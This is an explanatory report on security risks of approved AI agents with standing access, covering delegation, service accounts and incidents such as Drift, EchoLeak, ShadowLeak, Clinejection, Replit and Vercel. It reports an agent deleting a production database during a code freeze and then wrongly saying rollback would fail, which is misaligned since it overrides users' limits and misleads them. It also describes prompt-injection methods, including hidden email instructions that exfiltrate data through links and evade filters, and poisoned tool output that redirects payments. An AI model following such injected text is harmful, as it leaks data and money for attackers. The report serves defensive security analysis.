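# Security risks of sanctioned AI agents with standing access

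## What a sanctioned agent with standing access is

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose its next action and other programs to carry it out, such as searching a mailbox, opening a contract or changing a record. A sanctioned agent is one that an organisation has approved and knowingly connected to its systems. When staff use AI tools or agents for work without that approval, security teams call it shadow AI. Many sanctioned agents have standing access, which means permissions that stay in force even when the agent has no task that needs them. Anyone who gains control of such an agent can act through an identity that the organisation's other systems already trust.

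*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example of how an agent gets this access. An organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. It gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories "to reduce friction", and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Other agents later come to rely on the procurement agent's output. Suppose that the agent can email suppliers from its own mailbox, read and edit every contract in the repository, and release payments from the company's account, all of which have an obvious use in purchasing.

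### The working parts

The procurement agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or pay anyone on its own. A surrounding program gives it the task and any information received so far, carries out the step the model proposes, and passes back the result. This loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or some stopping point. Microsoft calls the surrounding program the orchestration layer in the documentation for its identity service, Entra ID.

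Most of the proposed steps are tool calls. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as "search the mailbox" or "create a payment", and it is often a thin wrapper around an interface that the email or finance system already offers to other software. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing tools to a model and passing the model's calls to those tools. Data sources such as the contract repository, a supplier's catalogue or a web search supply the text that the model reads. Memory keeps information from earlier steps and tasks.

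The last part is the agent's credentials, the keys and tokens that its tools present to other systems. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes credentials from permissions and grants. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one contract. A grant is the policy decision that confers permissions, and a credential lets the agent exercise them. The distinction matters because a credential can expire while the grant behind it stays in place.

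Suppose an office manager asks the agent to order forty more headsets from the supplier the company used in March. The orchestration layer adds the message to the model's context, alongside the general instructions the company wrote when it set up the agent. The model generates a request to search the contract repository for the March supplier. The contract tool sends that request to the repository with an access token, a credential that lets software call a service. The IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft of the main internet standard for such tokens, gives the example of a customer who lets a photo-printing service fetch pictures from a photo-sharing site without giving the service their password for that site.

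In a carefully built system, a gateway intercepts the search before it reaches the repository and consults a policy decision point, the service that allows or denies each request by checking it against policy. If the request is allowed, the repository returns the contract and the model reads the price terms. The agent then emails the supplier and makes a payment, with a fresh check on each call. The repository, the mail server and the finance system each log the time, the operation and the identity on the token. Finally, the agent tells the manager that the headsets are on their way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes the same sequence in general terms and notes that an agent may go back for more data or tools several times before it answers.

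The manager specified a goal but not the operations needed to reach it. The model could also have searched the web for a cheaper headset or asked another agent to compare quotes, and these routes need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) start their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, from this observation. They argue that each boundary the work crosses needs its own authorisation decision, because permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to somebody else.

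### Borrowed and own authority

The token in the headset order could have carried the manager's authority or the agent's own. Delegation lets an agent act on behalf of a named person or another agent, within stated limits. The manager signs in first, and the agent then receives a token that gives it access only to what the manager is allowed to use and has consented to let it use. Microsoft calls this attended access. Under unattended access, the organisation assigns permissions to the agent's own identity, and the agent signs in with no user involved. A procurement agent that pays recurring invoices overnight more or less has to work this way, because no user is there to sign in.

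An agent can borrow a person's rights in two ways. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for trading one token for another, defines them as impersonation and delegation. When the agent impersonates the manager, the token identifies only the manager, so the finance system sees the payment as the manager's. With delegation in the strict sense, the agent keeps its own identity. The token can then name both the manager, whose rights are in use, and the agent using them, so the finance system can apply different rules to the agent and log both names.

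Much current practice is closer to impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, reports that systems often log an agent's calls indistinguishably from the user's own actions. Agents that operate a web browser or desktop are even harder to tell apart from their users, because they press the same buttons a person would and bypass the interfaces where an access token could identify them.

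When the agent uses its own authority, the receiving system gets a token that identifies the agent and no person. How easy the agent is to find in the records then depends on the product. Microsoft's sign-in logs mark agents as AI agents. According to Microsoft, its audit logs by default give operations that an agent identity starts the same label as those of any other application. If the agent also needs a mailbox, as the procurement agent does, Entra ID can pair it with a special user account. The audit log records whatever the agent does through that account as the work of a user, so an investigator has to look up the account's identifier elsewhere to learn that no human was behind it.

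The same agent can use both borrowed rights and its own. It might order headsets with the manager's rights in the afternoon and pay invoices with its own at night, so anyone reviewing the payments later would need to know which authority each one used.

### Access that stays in force

Both borrowed and own authority can be standing. With standing access, the procurement agent can read every contract and pay any supplier, even when it has no order to fill. The alternative is to grant access per task, so that the agent holds none while idle. For the headset order, the company's systems would issue a just-in-time credential, which is created when an action needs it and expires soon afterwards. This credential would let the agent read only one contract and pay only one supplier. Granting access this way is the closest an organisation can come to least privilege, the rule that an identity holds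 only the permissions its task requires.

An agent can have standing access even if its access tokens expire quickly, because the underlying grant outlasts each token. Along with an access token, a service may issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens. Jones and colleagues say its purpose is to allow access when the user is no longer present. An agent with a working refresh token has standing access, and so does an agent that can request a new token under its own identity at any time.

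Parkinson and colleagues give an example from software development of an agent with much more access than its task needs. A coding assistant connects to GitHub, the code-hosting site, with an older type of token. With that token, the assistant can work in all the repositories open to its user and has about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. The user could have created a narrower token, but it might not cover the next task, which could be repairing a failing build and so require writing code, or the one after that, which could involve another repository.

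That sequence largely explains why organisations choose standing access. One broad grant is simple to set up, and the administrator does not have to predict what the agent will need. That prediction is hard even for specialists. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed.

Approvals also take time. South describes an advertising agent that turns a single instruction, to shift budget towards the adverts that attract the most clicks, into hundreds of calls within seconds. No marketing analyst could review them one at a time, and people who face a stream of prompts start to approve by reflex. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. The figure comes from one product, and most of the requests may have been reasonable.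 Still, a team that approves nine requests in ten will be tempted to grant standing permission instead.

The third attraction of standing access is unattended work. An agent may act hours or days after the instruction, when the original token has expired and the person who gave the instruction has gone home. This is a weaker reason for standing access than it seems, because South also describes an existing protocol that lets an agent send an approval request to the user's phone and carry on with other parts of the job while it waits. An organisation can therefore have background work without giving the agent every permission in advance, though there will be some delay on actions that need a human answer.

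With standing access, possession of a user's credential is also poor evidence that the user authorised any particular action. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that keep running between requests, uses the term "standing delegation" for authority that a user grants once and under which the agent picks its own actions. The paper proposes a record that connects each outside effect to the agent that caused it and to the delegation that covered it.

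### Agents and service accounts

Companies gave software standing access long before language models existed. A service account is an account that a program uses to sign in. A nightly job that copies invoices from the finance system to an archive might use one. Service accounts are one kind of non-human identity, a term for the accounts and credentials that software uses. Other kinds include API keys (secret strings that identify a calling program) and the identities of agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) reports that developers usually create long-lived credentials for service accounts, embed them in configuration files and attach standing permissions that nobody reviews. It also cites surveys by CyberArk, which sells identity security, that put the number of machine identities at several dozen for every human one.

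A procurement agent set up the same way has the same weaknesses. At first, it makes little difference whether a thief copies the agent's key or the invoice job's.

The two differ in what determines how they use the credential. A developer wrote every call that the invoice job makes, so a reviewer can read the code and know what the account will do tonight. If an invoice contains the sentence "pay this twice", the job only copies the sentence into the archive. Zhou and Zhang describe the general difference in terms of control flow, the order in which a program takes its steps. Conventional systems fix control flow in code and keep it separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent assembles it at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside content. The procurement agent reads suppliers' emails that its developer never saw, and those emails affect what it does next.

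This makes an unnecessary permission riskier. In the invoice job, a permission the code never uses lies idle until someone steals the credential or alters the program. The agent's model, however, can choose to use the same permission after reading its mail. Darapaneni and colleagues add that an agent can delegate to other agents, which moves its authority further from the person who granted it.

Microsoft also distinguishes agents from applications by lifespan. Application accounts are meant for a stable program with a known owner, while an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. This difference hardly applies to the procurement agent, which stays in place for months, like a traditional service account.

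Older methods of access control are still useful. South points out that an agent calling an outside service is a client application like any other, and that the established rules for such clients apply to it. But these methods check only who is asking and for what. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical procurement agent that places forty bad orders because of text on a vendor's catalogue page. Every access is authorised, because the agent's identity is valid and its role allows it to place orders.

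The catalogue page is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The agent becomes a confused deputy, a trusted program induced to use its permissions for someone who lacks them. A vendor that cannot approve a payment to itself could get the procurement agent to approve it. An identity's blast radius is everything an attacker could reach or change by compromising it. For the procurement agent, this covers the mailbox, all the contracts, the company's payments and the other agents that act on its outputs.

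To limit that damage, a company first has to know which agents it runs and what access they have. An agent registry is the authoritative list of approved agents and their owners, credentials and permissions. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, reports the Non-Human Identity Management Group's view that every identity an organisation issues needs to be listed in such a registry and have an owner of record. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that systems refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry.

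A registry entry does not show whether an approved agent is behaving as usual, so security teams also keep a behavioural baseline, a record of the agent's normal activity that they compare with new activity. The procurement agent's baseline might include its regular suppliers, its typical order size and the hours at which it pays. A fraudulent payment to a regular supplier for an ordinary sum would fit that baseline well, and it would reach the finance system under the same identity as the payment for the headsets.

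## How a sanctioned agent is taken over or exceeds its authority

An improper payment under the procurement agent's identity could start in four ways. A thief could copy the agent's token and use it from another computer. A supplier could send an email containing a prompt injection. An attacker could tamper with one of the agent's tools. Or the agent could pay the wrong bill with no attacker involved. The finance system might record all four identically, although the first three require very different things of an attacker.

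### Stolen credentials

In August 2025, someone used access tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to copy companies' records from Salesforce. Companies put Drift on their websites so that visitors can contact them. Hundreds had connected it to other services, mainly Salesforce, where they kept records of their clients, sales and support requests, and the tokens gave Drift standing access there.

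The break-in began months earlier. According to an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which Salesloft summarised on its *Trust Center* page, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code from it and looked around the company's systems. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. In September 2025 the news site CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment, or why Salesloft kept the tokens there.

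Google's threat report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker queried support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities, and exported large volumes of data. The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google judged that the main purpose was to harvest such credentials. Support cases are a good place to find them because customers asking for help sometimes paste in logs and keys.

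Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Exposure varied a great deal. The software company Elastic, for example, found that the attacker had not reached its Salesforce records, but that Drift's email connection had exposed one mailbox.

A post-mortem by Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, gives a detailed timeline of the attack on the company's Salesforce account. The attacker signed in with Drift's credential at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the kinds of record the account contained. Over the next two days, the attacker counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, the attacker returned on 16 August to count the support cases, and at 11:11 the next morning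 started a bulk export of their text. The export took a little over three minutes, and less than half a minute after it ended, the attacker deleted the export job to hide it.

Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. The attacker may also have already been using one victim's data against another. On 9 August, before entering Cloudflare's account, the attacker tried an API token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare thinks it could have come from another Drift customer's records.

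The victims discovered the breach late. According to the security company Field Effect, Salesloft confirmed it on 19 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Cloudflare learned that it was affected on 23 August, six days after the export. The attacker's last activity in Cloudflare's account was on 17 August, so the tokens were revoked too late to prevent the theft there.

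Salesloft at first said that the incident affected only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Salesloft could cancel the tokens it managed, but customers who had connected a service with their own API key had to revoke that key themselves, in each service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

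Google, Salesloft and Cloudflare describe an attacker who took tokens from a cloud environment and used them to call Salesforce directly. The attacker did not manipulate the chat agent or need to send it a message, so even a perfect model would not have prevented the theft. The attacker exploited Drift's standing access, which Salesloft held for hundreds of customers at once. A sales tool without AI, connected in the same way, would have been just as useful to the attacker.

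In the logs, the attacker appeared as the Drift connection, which each customer had approved. But the requests did not come from the network addresses that Salesloft publishes for Drift. They came from elsewhere, including rented cloud servers and the anonymising network Tor. Some also carried the name of an unfamiliar program, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Deleting the export job did not remove these traces, and Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining records, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft had alerted it.

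### Instructions in the content an agent reads

An attacker can start a prompt injection attack without any credentials. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers employees' questions using the emails and files they are allowed to open. It searches those sources for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can email an employee may therefore be able to get text into that context.

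In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft's Copilot, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure. The attacker has no account at the target company and cannot question Copilot, and can only send an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for the assistant. The instructions take effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question and its search retrieves the email along with internal files. Following the instructions, the model picks out sensitive details from its context and writes them into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loads that address automatically, as it would a picture, and the request carries the details to the attacker.

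Aim called the flaw "zero-click" because the employee does not have to click on anything, although someone does have to use Copilot. The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email was worded as a request to its human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but the attack went through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

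The EchoLeak attack could steal data through Copilot even though Copilot could not send an email on its own. It relied on Copilot's permission to read data and on an answer that could trigger an external request. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and some way to send data out. Willison had already seen related attacks in a dozen products. An agent that a company approves because it is "read-only" can still meet all three conditions.

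Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that there had been no exploitation in the wild. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a commercial product, which is all the evidence supports. Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

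The email told Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would have seen only what looked like a broken picture. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, that could leave no trace in the company's own records. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, when connected to a Gmail account, could read hidden text in an email and then visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. The agent made that visit from the provider's servers, so the employee's browser and the company's device monitoring might not record it. Like the Copilot flaw, ShadowLeak was found by researchers and had no known victims. The provider had fixed it by early August 2025.

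A case in 2026 involved an actual attacker. Cline makes a coding agent that developers install on their computers. The company ran another agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan published a chain of weaknesses in this setup. An unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

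According to reports summarised in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the attacker used prompt injection against the sorting agent, then tampered with a cache, a store of files that automated jobs on GitHub reuse, and so obtained a credential for publishing Cline's software. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the attacker published a new version of Cline on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. By 11:23 Cline had published a corrected version and marked the bad one as deprecated, and it revoked the credential that day.

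Cline found no malicious code in the release and no evidence that it had exposed users' data. The outcome was mild mainly because of what the attacker chose to publish, since the attacker could have used the same token to release something far worse. The attacker got in through text that an agent read as part of its job, then published the release with a conventional publishing credential that was still valid, so npm accepted it as coming from Cline.

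### A compromised tool and the confused deputy

Developers who installed that release received a compromised component, a program they trusted that an outsider had altered. In the procurement example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, an attacker similarly compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the use of the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

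Suppose the tool in the example is a currency converter, which the agent calls when a supplier quotes a price in dollars. The converter has no access to contracts or bank accounts, so the company approved it without much review. An attacker breaks into the systems of the converter's maker and changes what the tool returns.

The agent now uses the converter to get the price of forty headsets in pounds. The converter returns the correct figure, followed by a sentence stating that the supplier has a new bank account and that the agent should update the contract and settle the outstanding balance. The agencies warn that tools can pass arbitrary instructions back to a model in this way. The model treats the sentence as part of its task and generates two more tool calls, one to edit the contract and one to pay. The orchestration layer sends both with the agent's own token. The finance system checks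 the token, confirms that the agent is allowed to pay suppliers, and releases the money.

The agent became a confused deputy when it sent its token with a request that originated in the converter, which let the attacker use the agent's payment rights. The finance system correctly identified the agent and its permissions but had no information about where the request came from. A policy decision point would also have allowed the payment if it checked only whether this agent may pay suppliers.

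The attack is more direct if the converter runs inside the agent's own program, where it can read the agent's token. The attacker can then copy the token and call the finance system without involving the model, which is credential theft, as at Drift. The agencies' wording covers both versions, because their attacker inherits the agent's privileges and also issues "carefully crafted requests". A defender can stop the direct theft by keeping the token out of the converter's reach, but the converter can still return a false instruction.

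An insider can exploit the same confusion. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether the insider has the same right, so the agent deletes the logs, and part of the evidence with them.

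An attack can do more damage when a system relies on old permission checks. The guidance also describes a customer support agent that uses a scheduling component from another company. The system grants broad access at start-up and does not check again. When an attacker later compromises the component, the agent still relies on the earlier approval and calls sensitive account functions. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check on each request might have stopped this, because those functions were supposed to require one. It would help less in the procurement case, because paying suppliers is part of that agent's role.

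Records of the procurement attack would show a contract edit and a payment, both under a valid identity. The agencies expect such logs to look legitimate and delay detection. The sentence that would reveal the attack is in the converter's response, which the finance system never received. An investigator could find it only if the company had kept the tools' responses to the agent as well as a record of the agent's actions. Meanwhile, other agents that trust the procurement agent's output would keep using the altered contract.

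### Damage without an attacker

Replit sells a platform on which a user describes an application in plain language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted the app's live production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

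The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands on the database. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as instructions to the model, and SaaStr found that Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. The agent could reach the live data because the platform used a single database for both development and production. SaaStr admits that it had never thought this possible.

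Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and this agent was wrong about simpler matters. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature covers database changes as well as code. Anyone who relied on the agent's report might have given up on recoverable data.

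In a post of 20 July, reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this "unacceptable". Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the separation, which would have kept the agent away from the live records, but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The details of the warnings come only from SaaStr, and the app was still under construction, so the case is better evidence of how such a deletion can happen than of how much harm it would do to an established business.

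The agent used access that the platform had given it, so there was no intruder to look for. A database log would record its command in the same form as a deletion the user had requested. Only the conversation with the agent showed that Lemkin had forbidden changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example with the same difficulty, in which an agent with the goal of maximum uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into real outside systems, though during cybersecurity evaluations rather than business deployments.

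### Credentials, content and standing access

Only the theft at Drift required the attacker to obtain the agent's credential first. That took months of work inside Salesloft's systems, but the attacker could then choose the time, the queries and the speed, without needing a model to follow an instruction. EchoLeak and the poisoned currency converter require only that the agent read malicious text, but they give the attacker less control. Both fail if the model ignores the instruction, and EchoLeak also works only once an employee asks a suitable question. To plant the text, an outsider needs an email address for EchoLeak and a way into the toolmaker's systems for the currency converter. The Replit deletion involved neither a stolen credential nor malicious text.

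An attack can also start as one kind and become another. In the attack on Cline, text gave the attacker a path to a publishing token. A company that defended only against injected instructions would have missed the theft at Drift, while guarding only tokens would leave its agents open to the converter's message.

Standing access most clearly increased the damage in the Drift case. The attacker could use the tokens even when no website visitor was chatting, and so had five days to explore at Cloudflare before the export. Shorter-lived access tokens alone might not have helped much, because the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens. In the procurement example, the agent could pay a supplier while its task was to convert a price. If the company had granted payment rights only for payments that someone had requested, the finance system would have refused the converter's payment. At Replit,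 the agent could still delete live data during a freeze, when no task required it.

The effect of narrower access on EchoLeak is harder to judge. Copilot could search everything the employee was allowed to open, so narrower access would have left less to steal. But if the employee asked about a confidential project, access limited to that task would still have included the project's files, and the instructions in the email could have made Copilot leak their contents.

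## How a compromised sanctioned agent differs from shadow AI

The companies that lost data through Drift had approved the connection. If an employee had quietly connected a similar tool, the attacker might have taken the same records, but the security team would not have known there was a connection to check. The table compares a sanctioned agent that an attacker has compromised with shadow AI in its plainest form, a tool that nobody in charge knows about.

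| | Shadow AI | Compromised sanctioned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation know it exists? | Usually not, until someone looks for it | Yes, though perhaps not everything it can reach |
| How did it get access? | An employee pasted in data, clicked "Allow", or handed over a password or key | The organisation granted access, and an attacker then gained control of the credential, the agent's input or one of its tools |
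| What does its traffic look like? | Connections to an unfamiliar service, or the employee's own sign-in | An approved identity calling approved systems |
| Which control could stop it? | Blocking the service, or barring employees from connecting outside apps | Narrow permissions and a check on each action |
| Who answers for it? | The employee who connected it, and whoever left that possible | The agent's owner, whoever approved its permissions, and often a vendor |
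| What is the first response? | Cut it off, revoke any access it holds, and find out what data it received | Suspend the agent or its riskiest permissions, revoke its credentials, and separate its proper actions from the improper ones |

### Blocking a tool and judging an action

If someone in purchasing pastes a supplier's contract into a chatbot that the company has never reviewed, the hard part for the security team is finding out. After that, it can block the chatbot's address, and the company loses little because no official process depends on the tool. *Shady AI*, an article from the security vendor Radware, calls shadow AI "primarily a discovery problem" and the misuse of approved AI "primarily a control and behavior problem". Radware sells a product for both, but the distinction fits the incidents at Drift and Replit well.

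Now suppose the procurement agent emails the same contract to a stranger because of an instruction hidden in a message. The mail server receives a valid token and an ordinary email. The team cannot block the mail server, and if it switches the agent off, suppliers go unpaid. The team has to decide whether the company wanted this attachment to go to this recipient. It cannot tell from the agent's permissions alone because, as Radware points out, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential document, summarise it and send email, although nobody has agreed to let that summary leave the company. EchoLeak showed that a list of approved destinations does not settle the question either.

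A breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, involved the same difficulty. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone had been using its internal credentials without authorisation. Uber says that the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never fired. Fireworks was an approved supplier, not an agent, but someone using an approved agent's stolen token would look just as legitimate.

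Blocking also works less well against shadow AI than the table suggests. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that, according to the security company Netskope, 47% of generative AI users still reach these tools through personal, unmanaged accounts, either exclusively or alongside company-approved tools. An employee might use the same product through both a company account and a personal one. Blocking the product's address would stop both, so the security team needs a control that can tell the accounts apart.

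### How common unapproved use is

According to the executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 45% of employees regularly use AI on their corporate devices, "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. This includes people who use only the assistant their employer pays for. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly incorrectly cites Verizon as finding that employees' use of unapproved AI tools has tripled to 45% of the workforce.

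The mistake probably began at Verizon. The opening highlights of its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describe the 45% as use of unapproved "shadow AI", but the release later describes it as frequent use of AI tools in general.

Verizon's figure for non-corporate accounts is a better indication of unapproved use. On corporate devices, 67% of users reach AI services through such accounts, slightly fewer than the year before. If that share also held among regular users, about 30% of all employees would be regular users with a non-corporate account. This estimate is rough because the 67% may include occasional users. A private account is also an imperfect sign of unapproved use, since some employers let staff use a free tool without buying company accounts. The summary does not define "regular" use, and its data run from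 October 2024 to November 2025, so they miss the personal agents that companies released in 2026.

Verizon also analysed alerts from data loss prevention software, which flags sensitive material leaving a company. Shadow AI was the third most common type of non-malicious insider action in those alerts, and its share had risen fourfold in a year. Employees most often submitted source code, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the policy violations.

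All these figures describe people who use AI services or upload material to them. They do not count unapproved agents that hold tokens for company systems, which could do more damage than a chatbot with one pasted document. A survey by the identity-security vendor Saviynt, which O'Reilly also cites, is slightly more relevant because it covers tools running in production. In that survey, 75% of chief information security officers had found unsanctioned ones. But the 75% includes companies with only one such tool, so it gives little indication of how many there are or what access they have.

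### Cases between the two

Many organisations do not clearly distinguish approved AI from unapproved AI. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), only 38% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study of data breaches required IT approval before deploying AI, down from 45% in 2025. In the others, a department could rely on an agent that nobody had formally approved or rejected.

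Employees' personal agents are a growing case of this kind. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes how they reach work systems. An employee may click "Allow" when the agent asks for access to a work account, save a work password in the agent's browser, or give it an API key. An agent installed on the employee's laptop can reach whatever the laptop can reach. The article, which is promotional in tone, argues that companies cannot keep these agents out and should manage them instead. But an administrator can close the "Allow" route by blocking employees from connecting outside apps.

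The password route is harder to block because the agent's login looks like the employee's. Such a personal agent starts as shadow AI, but its traffic resembles that of a sanctioned agent using an employee's access rights. The security team has to find the agent and may then still have to judge its actions one at a time.

A break-in at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, began with an AI tool that an employee had chosen on their own. Vercel (2026) traces it to a compromise of Context.ai, the tool's maker. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into their Vercel account. From there the attacker entered a Vercel environment and decrypted environment variables, which are settings where customers store data such as passwords and API keys. The attacker could read only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel first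 identified a limited subset of affected customers, then a small number of additional accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, and closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the connection. It describes a consumer product, launched in June 2025, whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let that grant cover its company workspace. An intruder in Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment probably stole some consumer users' access tokens and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's workspace. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the start of the intrusion to about February 2026, when malware infected Context.ai.

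Vercel's bulletin does not mention whether the company had approved the tool. An employee signed up for it directly, which suggests shadow AI, but Vercel's settings had in effect accepted the connection, and the attacker then entered with a valid token, as in the Drift case. Neither company reports that anyone manipulated an agent. Requiring review before employees connect outside apps could have prevented the grant. Once access was granted, an administrator could have found the app in the list of connected apps. Vercel has published the app's identifier so other companies can check their own lists.

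Vercel emphasizes the compromise of a third-party tool, while Context.ai emphasizes the employee's broad consent and Vercel's settings. Both accounts can be true, because Context.ai stored the stolen token and Vercel could have limited the access any such token gave.

The response was slow because no single organisation could see the whole problem. Context.ai detected the intruder in March, hired investigators and informed one customer it had identified as affected. It also shut down the cloud environment, but the intruder had already copied the tokens. Context.ai did not learn of the probable theft until April, with information from Vercel. If Context.ai had been an approved vendor, Vercel would at least have had a contract with it and a person to call, although Drift's customers had both and still heard too late.

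An approved product can also acquire access that nobody reviewed. Radware describes an assistant that a company approves for summarising documents but that gradually gains the ability to read email, query customer records, call outside tools and modify data. A vendor may have added some of these features and an employee others, each for a sensible reason. The company still lists one approved assistant, but the assistant's blast radius is now many times larger. This agent is easy to find, and blocking it would disrupt the work the company bought it for. Radware recommends a new review whenever an agent gets a new tool, data source or permission. Otherwise, reviewers could end up investigating an action they did not know the agent could take.

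Radware notes that a company may discover a shadow agent and approve it without a proper security review. The agent is then sanctioned but keeps the same permissions it had before.

An approved agent may keep running after its owner leaves the company. O'Reilly says companies should review leftover access, including agents whose original owner has moved on. Closing the owner's account may stop an agent that borrows the owner's rights, but an agent with its own identity can go on paying invoices for months with nobody responsible for it. The company once knew about this agent but no longer knows who can explain what it is for. An investigator who finds a strange payment has no one to ask whether it was proper, and an administrator may leave the agent running for fear of breaking something.

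### Insider risk or old faults

A compromised sanctioned agent resembles a corrupt employee, because both have genuine credentials and a legitimate reason to be in the system. Schuett (2026) makes this comparison in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Schuett argues that traditional controls are not enough for autonomous software that can improvise with legitimate credentials. However, those agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, so the incident is better evidence that agents improvise than that they abuse access their own organisation gave them.

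Figures on human insiders give the analogy some indirect support. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, organisations took an average of 260 days to identify and contain a breach by a malicious insider and 267 days for one through a vendor or other supplier, compared with 241 days for breaches overall. IBM describes both types as attacks on trust, and an attacker who acts through an approved agent also exploits trust. However, the differences are fairly small, and none of these figures is about agents.

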